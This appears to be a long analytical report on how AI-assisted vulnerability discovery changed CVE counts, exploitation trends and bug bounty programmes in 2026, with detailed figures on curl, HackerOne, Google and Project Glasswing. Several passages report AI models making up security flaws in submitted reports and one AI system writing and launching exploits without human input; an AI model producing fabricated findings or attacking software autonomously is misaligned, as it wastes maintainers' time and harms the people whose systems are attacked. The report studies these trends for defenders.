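| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1,804 | 2,035 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | 1,770 | 2,561 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 1,667 | 5,422 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 1,718 | 8,491 |

In January the register was growing barely faster than a year earlier. By October it was growing four times as fast, and the number of serious flaws had risen almost fivefold.

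The register grew faster than forecasters expected. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicted 59,427 entries for the year in February and raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The register held 56,913 entries at the end of August and 71,837 at the end of September, so it passed the new forecast with three months of the year left. One of the forecasters had expected 5,784 entries in October, about a third of the real number (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). Gamblin's model was trained on daily counts up to the end of April, when the newest AI models had barely begun to affect the register. At the end of September, Greig (2026), in *Google*, cited a projection of 96,000 for the year, which the register passed in November.

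### What a CVE count measures

A CVE is a record that somebody chose to publish, so the total depends on who may publish records and how thorough they are. GitHub, for example, has been registering many security notices that had never received CVEs. Its new entries rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. New entries across the whole register rose by about 4,300 between those periods, so GitHub's increase of 3,528 equals about four-fifths of the net rise. VulnCheck, a security company that registers flaws nobody else has claimed, went from 26 entries to 837. Gamblin concluded in May that software had not suddenly become less secure and that the register was becoming more complete.

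Changes in reporting rules also affect the totals. Epoch AI notes that the Linux project gained the right to issue CVEs in February 2024 and then registered thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025. Every flaw also counts equally, whether it is in Windows or in a plug-in that fifty websites use.

Better record-keeping explains most of the growth in the spring but probably not in the autumn. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck together to add about 1,350 entries a month from May to December, less than a tenth of October's total. Unless they far exceeded that forecast, most of the new entries came from elsewhere. Epoch AI also looked at just 21 major software makers and open-source projects, to leave out less reliable sources. In June these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in any month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview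 in April. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's new entries to AI-assisted searching.

Even that doesn't measure how much AI has improved each search. Epoch AI warns that part of the rise may come from more interest in finding flaws. If twice as many people search and each finds twice as many flaws, the total quadruples, although the tools have only doubled what each person finds.

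The register also leaves out much of what people find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives trusted partners the company's strongest models to search for flaws in their own software. In May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that only 126 of them had become published CVEs by the middle of the year. By 9 November, the number of CVEs credited to Anthropic had reached 442, about 0.5% of the year's entries. Many of the other findings may be false alarms, duplicates or flaws still waiting for a fix. Flaws that attackers find and keep secret don't appear in the register until someone else discovers them.

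### How many flaws do attackers use?

To see whether more known flaws mean more attacks, researchers compare the register with lists of flaws that attackers have exploited. The best known is CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck keeps a broader one, and Garrity counted 495 additions to it in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The additions equalled 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

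Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own count of exploited flaws in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the totals as 141 from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), written for Cisco's security research team, Talos, reports that CVEs had risen 105% by the end of September compared with a year earlier, and additions to CISA's list had risen 37%. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, combines several lists and counts each flaw once.

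| List | What it counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's | New additions, including old flaws | 495 in January–June 2026 | About 450 in July–December 2025 |
| Google's | Exploited flaws that Google recorded | 141 in January–August 2026 | 127 in all of 2025 |
| CISA's | New additions, including old flaws | Up 37% in a year | Up 30% from 2024 to 2025 |
| Several lists combined | First listing anywhere | 674 in January–August 2026 | 852 in all of 2025 |

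The totals differ partly because VulnCheck and CISA accept different evidence. VulnCheck drew on first reports of attacks from 79 organisations, and CISA was the first to report an attack for only 19 of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attackers use 61 of these flaws against them, only 12 of which had been added to CISA's list.

Google's count also appears to be smaller because it leaves out old flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026. Google calculates that attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws published that year, which matches its count of 141 out of about 61,000. Comparing this eight-month total with a twelve-month one hides how fast the count has grown. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, or by about two-thirds.

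Zero Day Clock shows published and exploited flaws side by side but deliberately does not divide one total by the other. Suppose the register gains 40,000 entries in a year and attackers start using 800 flaws, a ratio of 2%. If GitHub then registers another 20,000 old flaws that nobody attacks, the ratio falls to 1.3%, although computers are no safer. The two totals also cover different sets of flaws, because many newly exploited flaws entered the register years earlier. Attackers have also had little time by the end of June to use a flaw published that month.

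The past few years support Zero Day Clock's caution. According to Cisco Talos' *Enough Ripples, And You Change The Tide*, the number of new CVEs rose by 38% in 2024, while CISA added 186 flaws to its list, one fewer than in 2023. In 2025 CISA's additions rose by 30%, while Epoch AI's table shows new CVEs rising by only about 20%. The ratio of CISA's additions to new CVEs therefore fell sharply and then rose, but these changes reveal little about the danger.

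Zero Day Clock does publish a ratio when both counts cover the same group of flaws. It takes the flaws published in a given year and counts how many were attacked within 90 days. In its example, attackers used 270 of every 10,000 critical flaws and 92 of every 10,000 rated high. Severity therefore helps predict which flaws will be attacked, but 61% of the attacked flaws were rated below critical, because far more flaws have those lower ratings.

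However, the site may be too confident in saying that the growth of the exploited lists wasn't caused by more organisations being able to issue CVEs. CISA lists an exploited flaw only if it has a CVE number. Garrity observes that the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 closely follows the work of companies that began numbering flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, a popular program for running websites. Better record-keeping may have raised both counts, though by different amounts.

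### Are the flaws that AI finds more dangerous?

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws whose published records credit AI with helping to find them. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall ratio. With only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

Google found that AI tends to discover more serious flaws. Half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important software. It also says that public records undercount the flaws AI finds, because CVEs have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

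Garrity concludes that claims about AI and security go beyond the evidence, and that the effect so far is "real but modest". That conclusion is fair for flaws found by people who report them. The sample provides little evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, since attackers don't ask for credit. A low rate of attack may even show that reporting works, if makers fixed the flaws and customers installed the fixes before anyone could exploit the flaws.

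### How soon do attacks begin?

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's count. That drop alone doesn't show that attackers have become a third faster, because the full breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more complicated.

| First evidence of attack | Share of newly exploited flaws, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
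|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

In both years, about 38% of the exploited flaws had been attacked by the end of their first month after publication. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. But among the flaws attacked by the end of that first month, a larger share were first attacked shortly after publication rather than before it. VulnCheck recorded 80 flaws first attacked 1–31 days after publication in all of 2025, and 75 in the first half of 2026 alone, so the monthly number nearly doubled.

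Google's figures support the same conclusion. Google counted an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Subtracting these from the monthly totals leaves between two and three n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026, so most of the growth came from flaws that already had a public fix. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study fixes, announcements and sample exploits than to look for unknown flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one attack system does this without human input.

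The two sources define zero-day slightly differently, though. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a fix was public, while VulnCheck's top group depends on the date of the CVE. If a maker publishes a fix on Monday, attackers first exploit the flaw on Tuesday and the CVE appears on Wednesday, VulnCheck puts the flaw in its top group but Google counts it as an n-day.

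Some security companies report much faster attacks. In Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, although Rapid7 saw AI in just 8% of the incidents it tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). CrowdStrike found that when a sample exploit was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of its release.

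These figures probably differ so much from VulnCheck's 80 days because each company includes different flaws. A flaw from 2015 that attackers first use in 2026 counts as a delay of about 11 years, so including many old flaws makes attacks look much slower. If flaws more than a year old are left out, the share of flaws in VulnCheck's data that came under attack within a month rises from 38% to about 55%. CrowdStrike's sample contains only flaws with public exploits, which are the easiest for attackers to use quickly.

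A public exploit doesn't always work, either. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 sample exploits and write-ups by mid-August, a monthly rate about 40% higher than in 2025. AI-generated fake exploits were common for well-known flaws, and many other submissions contained no exploit code.

Long-term charts exaggerate how much faster attacks have become. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, criticised an earlier version of that site for starting in 2018, when almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws. If attackers used a flaw in 2018 but researchers only recorded it in 2021, the delay looks like three years. For flaws from 2026, long delays are missing, because today's data can't include any that attackers first use in 2029. Both effects make attacks seem to speed up even if attackers haven't changed. Listing dates are also a poor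 guide to when attacks start, since ready-made exploit tools often appear days, weeks or years before CISA lists the flaw, according to runZero's *KEVology*.

The most useful result for an organisation deciding what to fix may be that few new flaws come under attack quickly. Garrity counted about 200 that attackers used within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). By Epoch AI's totals, the share of newly published flaws attacked within a month fell from about 0.8% in the first half of 2025 to 0.6% a year later. The number of urgent fixes hardly changed, but they became harder to pick out.

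### Is there only so much code?

If AI is working through a fixed number of old mistakes, new entries should eventually slow. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) makes this argument for Talos. Most of the new finds come from decades-old code in widely used products. AI finds known kinds of mistake more thoroughly than people did but hasn't discovered a new kind. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes Talos's comparison with format-string flaws, which come from careless handling of text. Researchers recognised these as a new kind of flaw in 2000, found more each year until 2005, and then found fewer. Talos expects AI's finds to follow a similar curve as makers clear the backlog and use AI to check new code before releasing it.

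The argument is plausible, but format-string flaws are a narrow kind of mistake that programmers could learn to avoid, whereas AI is finding many kinds of flaw at once. Each new model may also find flaws that the previous one missed, so a program that looks clean after one search may turn out to have more six months later. The counts would then peak several times, and researchers couldn't tell from the first decline whether few flaws were left or the current models had found all they could.

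So far there is hardly any sign of a peak. The monthly total grew by between 14% and 26% every month from May to October. In the first three weeks of November, the daily average was only about 5% higher than in October. That could be the start of levelling off, but three weeks is too short to judge, especially as software makers often publish fixes in monthly batches.

New code could keep the number of flaws from shrinking. Suppose programmers who use AI write three times as much code as before, with half as many flaws per line. They would then add 50% more flaws than they used to.

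ProjectDiscovery, which makes security tools, argues that more code written faster means more flaws. It points out that the number of CVEs grew by 32% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, as AI coding tools spread. But the timing is weak evidence, because in the same years Linux changed how it reports flaws and more organizations gained the right to issue CVEs.

Software for running AI systems gives a clearer example of new code bringing new flaws. Google counted 2,076 flaws in this software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them in 2026. About half of the 2026 flaws were in programs that coordinate AI agents, most of which hardly existed a few years ago. These 1,500 flaws are less than 3% of all the year's entries, so they can't explain the overall surge. The counts also don't show how much of the code AI wrote. But they do show that an industry can create new flaws while researchers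 are still clearing old ones.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, a Google Cloud executive, combines the optimistic and pessimistic views. DeSouza expects AI checks during development to make code harder to attack than ever, but sees a dangerous period before that, while defenders are still repairing existing software. Published flaws stay useful to attackers too: about a third of the flaws that CISA added to its list in 2026 had CVEs from 2025 or earlier.

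### Are attackers using a wider range of flaws?

If the number of attackers now matters more than their resources, the lists of exploited flaws should be more varied. They are, at least to some extent. The monthly rate of new listings in Zero Day Clock's combined count rose by about 19% from 2025 to 2026, and the other lists also grew. However, most of these figures end in June, August or September, before or near the start of the rise in attacks that the NCSC described.

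Cornelißen, citing The Register, reports that VulnCheck's list had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. If that count is comparable with the 495 for the first half of the year, the list grew by nearly 200 flaws a month from July, more than twice the earlier rate. Zero Day Clock had counted only 674 flaws across several lists, including VulnCheck's, by the end of August, so most of the increase would have come after August.

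This weakens the reassuring conclusion that exploitation is lagging behind discovery. If about 1.4% of a much larger number of CVEs were exploited, the number of exploited flaws would have grown almost as fast as the number of published ones since the summer. But VulnCheck might have added a large batch of older evidence, which would produce the same jump without any change in attacks. The NCSC also said that the autumn's attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden increase in the variety of flaws exploited.

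Since 2021, the number of newly exploited flaws in website programs and plug-ins has risen from 6.1 to 25.8 a month, while the number in operating systems has barely changed, from 6.9 to 7.3. Zhuo and colleagues argue that cheap exploits make it worthwhile to attack software with few users, which would produce this pattern. But companies have also expanded their numbering of flaws most for website programs and plug-ins, and much of the rise came before AI agents could develop exploits.

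Many attackers still use the same flaws. In February 2026, a flaw that an AI research agent had found in a BeyondTrust remote-access program became public. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. An organisation that installs the fix stops all six groups from using the flaw against it. According to Cisco Talos, the React flaw became the most attacked flaw of 2025 in the last three weeks of the year, and the next two on the list dated from 2017 and 2021.

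This pattern gives little support to the idea that many independent searchers will beat a defender because each finds something different. If that were already happening on a large scale, zero-days should have risen at least as fast as n-days. Google's monthly average for zero-days rose from eight to 11, but VulnCheck's closest equivalent fell slightly, from about 21 to 19. Small attackers seem to gain more from flaws that others have found and published, which a skilled gang can use just as easily.

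Google counted 22 zero-days in August, twice the year's monthly average. One high month could be chance, and victims often discover zero-day attacks late, so the figures for that autumn may still rise. Several more months like August would be better evidence that many attackers are finding new flaws themselves, although a few well-funded groups could also be responsible.

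## What do bug bounties show about large numbers of small searchers?

In a bug bounty, many people separately search one organisation's software and have to report a flaw to be paid for it. This is the nearest lawful equivalent to many criminals searching the same program. Criminals don't publish how many of them searched or what they found, but bounty records show how much a crowd finds, how often its members find the same flaw and how much work they create for the organisation.

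### How a bounty pays

To run a bug bounty, an organisation lists the products outsiders may test and sets a payment for flaws of each severity. Many organisations use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to receive the reports and pass on the payments. A false report earns nothing, but during triage somebody still has to read it and try to reproduce the problem.

Even a correct report can earn nothing. Sridhar and Ng (2021) explain in *Hacking for good* that only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and that researchers hardly coordinate with each other. Google warns in *Duplicates* that researchers can lose weeks of work because somebody else reported the same flaw days, hours or, in one case, seconds earlier. That risk lasts until the maker fixes the flaw, which took a median of 52 days in Sridhar and Ng's data.

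Public bug bounty programmes accept reports from anyone, while private ones accept them only from invited researchers. Sridhar and Ng cite figures showing that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Organisations that opened their programmes to more people therefore had more invalid reports to sort through well before AI could write reports.

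### What crowds found before capable AI

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues used public records from 35 HackerOne programmes to test whether more researchers find more flaws (*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, 2016). The number of rewarded finds grew in proportion to *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of researchers in a programme, so a programme with ten times as many researchers would have about 12.6 times as many finds. The rewarded finds were mostly different flaws, since organisations don't normally pay for duplicates.

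Each researcher found only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. Total earnings after *k* finds grew as *k*^1.40, but the chance of reaching *k* finds fell as *k*^−1.85. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore fell as *k*^−0.45, and at the tenth find it was about a third of what it was at the first. For a researcher working across many programmes, the expected payoff instead rose slowly, as *k*^0.19. Researchers therefore had good reason to move on, and after ten weeks a typical programme received finds at about 40% of its first-week rate.

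Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a different mix of skills and habits, so a newcomer can find what others missed. The exponent of 1.10 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It comes from comparing different programmes, and a company with a lot of flawed software may attract more researchers and also give them more to find. The data were records of rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, everyone counted had found at least one flaw, and the number of finds was bound to rise with the number of people.

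Sridhar and Ng had better data, including private programmes, with more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020 covering over 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has an interest in the answer. Their main difficulty was separating cause from effect, because slow responses can put researchers off, but receiving many reports can also slow a company's responses. They therefore used each programme's response times from three months earlier. They also used the number of recent data breaches in the US to predict how many new programmes would start, because breaches in the news may push companies to join.

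They found that the size of the reward had little effect on the number of valid reports. The price elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2, so doubling the reward would bring only about 7–15% more. That estimate is probably too low, because the data didn't include how serious each flaw was. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners, who want experience and a reputation, care least about price, and that the best researchers care more. The company's size also made almost no difference, so a small firm with modest rewards could still benefit.

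Researchers contributed very unevenly, however. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7% produced nearly 40% of valid reports. They also cite an average annual cost of $85,000 for programmes that found 156 flaws each, or about $545 per flaw. That figure excludes platform fees and the staff time spent on triage, which AI has since made much more expensive.

### curl after the money stopped

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports on his blog for years, including in *The pressure* (May 2026). The bounty began in April 2019. Of the 415 reports in an early tally, 64 described real security flaws and 77 described ordinary bugs. By the time the bounty ended, researchers had found 87 confirmed flaws and earned over $100,000, or about $1,150 per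 flaw.

The confirmed share of curl's bug reports had usually been above 15%, but it fell below 5% in 2025. Many reports described flaws that an AI model had made up, and others exaggerated minor problems. The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. It moved its reporting to GitHub, found the system there unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

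The number of reports dropped at first. In mid-March, Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week* (2026), noted that no reporter had questioned the missing reward. But by 22 April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15–16% of them described real flaws. Nearly all the reporters used AI, and most of their reports were now good.

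Better reports didn't reduce the work of sorting them. Out of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 weren't security flaws. The volume then doubled and the valid share rose to 15.5%, so for every 100 reports curl had received before, it now received 200, of which 169 weren't security flaws. The team was learning of about six times as many real flaws, but it also had to reject nearly 80% more reports. The rejected reports were often useful, since many described ordinary bugs. In May, *The pressure* put the rate at more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. The team stopped taking reports for all of July to recover.

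Ending the payments may have driven off some people who were only after money, but it can't explain the improvement by itself. AI models were getting better at the same time, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Rewards don't fully explain the earlier flood of false reports either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, but HackerOne's figures showed no significant increase in their reports while curl's rose sharply.

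According to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, by the autumn of 2026 curl had confirmed 81 flaws that year, almost as many as in the nearly seven years when it paid bounties for them. Small searchers did not find them all. The security company Aisle had found 35 flaws in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual ever had. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanner, found the most serious flaw of the year. Companies like these don't need a bounty, because finding a flaw in famous software is good publicity for their tools. In curl's case, AI made a large crowd more productive, but a few organisations with staff and computing power still found a disproportionate share of the flaws.

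### More reports from how many people?

The platforms saw the same surge. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or poor. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty in April for the same reason. HackerOne has reported a 76% rise in submissions, with the valid share steady at 25%. For every 100 reports it used to receive, 25 of them valid, it would now receive 176, 44 of them valid.

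The number of bug reports can rise faster than the number of people sending them. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, told the Financial Times that poor reports came from beginners and from experienced researchers whose agents had misled them. A third group was skilled AI developers who had built systems that scan software and submit reports automatically. One of these developers could send as many reports as hundreds of beginners.

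Existing bug bounty researchers may have adopted AI quickly. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), published by Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, reports that the share of submissions whose researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026. This rise could have happened without any new researchers joining. The real share may be higher, since some researchers may not have disclosed their AI use.

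### What a false report costs

In December 2023, someone reported a serious flaw in curl that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, spent 19 minutes reading the code three times before he asked the reporter where the flaw was. After several more exchanges, he closed the report that afternoon. Nineteen minutes is a reasonable minimum estimate of the time it takes to review a convincing false report.

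Let *B* be the reward for a valid report, *v* the share of reports that are valid, *t* the hours spent on each false one and *w* the cost of an hour's work. The organisation's cost for each valid report is then:

*C* = *B* + *w* × *t* × (1 − *v*)/*v*

The table shows only the cost of checking false reports, assuming that an hour of a skilled programmer's time costs $100. It leaves out the valid report, which takes the same time to check in every case.

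| Valid share | False reports per valid one | Cost at 19 minutes each | Cost at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | $95 (57 minutes) | $600 (6 hours) |
| 15% | 5.7 | $179 (1 hour 48 minutes) | $1,133 (11 hours) |
| 5% | 19 | $602 (6 hours) | $3,800 (38 hours) |

When the valid share falls from 25% to 5%, the cost of false reports per valid one rises more than sixfold. With curl's average reward of $1,150 included, the total per valid report would rise from about $1,245 to $1,750 if each false report took 19 minutes, and from $1,750 to $4,950 if each took two hours. A large company could afford even $4,950. A project like curl has only a few people who know the code well enough to judge a report, so in the most expensive case, losing 38 hours of their time may hurt it more than losing $3,800.

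If an automated system can produce a report for $1 and a valid one earns $1,150, the sender profits even when only one report in 1,000 is valid. To find that one, the organisation would have to spend 316 hours reading 999 false reports, at 19 minutes each. Cheap attempts pay off in the same way for a clumsy attacker who nearly always fails.

People have often suggested that curl charge a fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create work, and because a fee might put off people with real flaws to report. The fee would also have to be fairly high to make much difference. With a $1,150 reward, a $20 fee would deter only senders whose reports were valid less than about 2% of the time. Someone with one valid report in 20 would still earn about $37 per report on average.

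Automatic filters may work better. One contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), said that having AI agents screen reports was trivial and extremely effective, and HackerOne now offers its customers such checks. Suppose a filter removes 90% of false reports but also 10% of valid ones. If 5% of reports were valid before filtering, 32% would be valid afterwards, and a person would read about two false reports for each valid one instead of 19. The organisation would also miss one in ten of the real flaws reported to it, and an attacker might find them later.

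Well-resourced senders produce false alarms too. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed security flaws on 5 November, and the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The 11% confirmation rate was lower than curl's average for the year, though the team had recently become stricter about what counted as a flaw.

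### New prices and entry rules

HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins, quoted in The Stack, says projects can limit AI-generated reports without ending rewards, but open-source projects may find this harder because they are open and have limited resources. Several large companies have changed their bug bounty rules since the summer of 2026. GitHub announced in July that it was restructuring its program (Cassell, *Next chapter*, 2026), and it now runs one public program and one private one, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

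Google went further. In March it began asking for stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws in its open-source software. On 1 October it stopped taking reports of flaws in those products through that bounty, because the "vast majority" of automated reports were invalid. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, adds that Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain and will give an update in early 2027. One of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a common type in the company's websites. A company with its own agents has less need of outside searchers for flaws that an agent can find easily.

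curl did almost the opposite. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to keep only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to use the minor flaws before a fix is ready.

The highest rewards are still rising. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, reports that payouts on HackerOne rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to its chief executive, Kara Sprague. She also says that it will become harder to earn money from routine flaws. In the company's survey of researchers, which Zorz also cites, 68% said that AI had pushed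 them towards more complex flaws with higher rewards. If the 26% rise in payouts and the 76% rise in submissions cover similar periods, the average payment per valid report fell by more than a quarter.

Falling prices for routine flaws suggest that the people and companies searching with AI can already find plenty of them. The flaws that still earn large bounties often depend on how a particular business works, such as one that lets someone abuse its refund process. An attacker has to understand the victim to find these, so skill matters more than the number of attackers, at least until models improve.

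### Do people with similar models find the same flaws?

Maillart and colleagues' explanation for why crowds work depends on people thinking differently from one another. Sprague doubts that adding more models brings the same variety, especially if they were trained on similar data and examine the same targets. She has a commercial interest in this view because she runs a company that sells access to human researchers, but the first reports from software projects partly support her.

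Perhaps the most useful figure comes from Samba, a program for sharing files between computers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated in May that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs had been reported more than once. The highest rate that Herr and colleagues found before AI was 22%, for Android. Bagnall's figure is a rough guess for one project with no earlier figure to compare it to, so it doesn't prove that AI increased the overlap. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, also saw independent groups that used AI report the same flaw before its details were public.

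The contributor who recommended AI filters disagreed. They had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and had not heard that any was a duplicate. If a third of Samba's valid flaws had exactly two reporters each and the rest had one, a quarter of the valid reports would be repeats. At that rate, the chance of sending 12 valid reports with no repeats would be about 3%. The other project may have had less overlap than Samba, or it may not have checked the reports yet.

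Bagnall also noticed that each false report was wrong in a different way. If that holds elsewhere, a second report of the same problem is strong evidence that the problem is real and that an attacker with a similar model could find it too. Duplicate reports annoy the people who triage them, but they also help show which flaws to fix first.

Some overlap has causes other than the models. Stenberg describes "an army" of researchers who point their AI tools at curl whenever it announces new fixes, looking for similar mistakes nearby. They all start from the same clue at the same time, so even people with very different models might find the same flaw. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he also wrote that he expected more duplicates than usual after the July break, because reports people had been holding back might all arrive at once.

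Some people in the mailing-list discussion argued that developers should treat any flaw found with AI as already public, since someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Samba's figure only partly supports this, because about two-thirds of its valid flaws had only one reporter. But attackers don't send in reports, so nobody knows how many of those flaws they had also found. The figure suggests that real searchers' findings overlap more than they would if everyone searched independently, but less than if everyone found the same flaw.

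### Criminals need no triage

A bounty hunter has to convince a busy person that a flaw is real, but a criminal can have an agent test it on the target. If each attempt costs $1 and one in 20 works, the criminal spends an average of $20 per success. False findings that take a defender hours to check use little more than computing time for an attacker, although failed attempts may set off alarms. Pausing a bounty programme or tightening its entry rules reduces the defender's workload but doesn't stop attackers.

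Duplicate discoveries also matter less to criminals than to bounty hunters. Bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw, but a thief can still rob a different victim using a flaw that another thief has already used.

Criminals can also choose targets that bounty hunters can't legally touch. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne finding that 93% of the companies on Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest had no policy allowing outsiders to report flaws safely. Smaller organisations with old software are even less likely to have one. Bounty data therefore mostly cover organisations that want to hear about their flaws and have somebody to read the reports, and contain little about the weak targets that a criminal with cheap agents would probably prefer.

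A bounty hunter's work ends with a convincing report, but a criminal still has to turn the flaw into money. Nearly all of curl's confirmed flaws were minor, and many needed combinations of settings that real users would rarely choose. Such a flaw counts as a valid report but may be worthless to a thief. Bounties also attract students and professionals who would never break the law, so growth in the number of bounty hunters is a poor guide to growth in crime.

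A few people may move between bounty hunting and crime. In Sridhar and Ng's data, where the median programme received four valid reports a month, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer than otherwise similar companies. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had suggested that some researchers sell flaws to criminals when that pays better, and flaws in banks are easy to turn into money. But banks may also receive fewer reports because their security is better. Maillart and colleagues recommended quick and easy payments partly to keep researchers away from the black market, so closing bounties could push some researchers towards it, though their weak response to price suggests that most would not go.

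During curl's July break, the team received only one report, an email to Stenberg's private address, because everyone else respected the notice or waited. An attacker could keep searching for flaws all month. Stenberg wrote afterwards that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything, but he would be surprised if they had.

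## Can software makers and public registers keep up?

Large software makers have several advantages over attackers. They can read the source code their programmers wrote, while anyone attacking a closed product such as Windows usually has to work from the finished program. AI companies let some of them use the strongest models before the public can. One fix also protects every customer who installs it. A fix that costs $10,000 to make and reaches a million customers costs a cent per customer, whereas an attacker has to spend something on every new victim.

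With open-source software, attackers can read the code too. Its users still share the benefit of each fix, but the people who maintain a project and have to make the fix are often a few volunteers. Large companies build open-source components into their own products, so their security also depends on how fast those volunteers can work.

### What Glasswing found and how much got fixed

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners searched their own products with Claude Mythos Preview, and most of them found hundreds of serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

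Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of this work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the flaws which partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software never appear in Anthropic's public record. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source projects.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
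| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write the reports. The firms had checked only 17% of the findings and confirmed 94% of those. If they did all of that work in the seven months after April, they checked about 900 findings a month. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take almost three years, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic says it knows of many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

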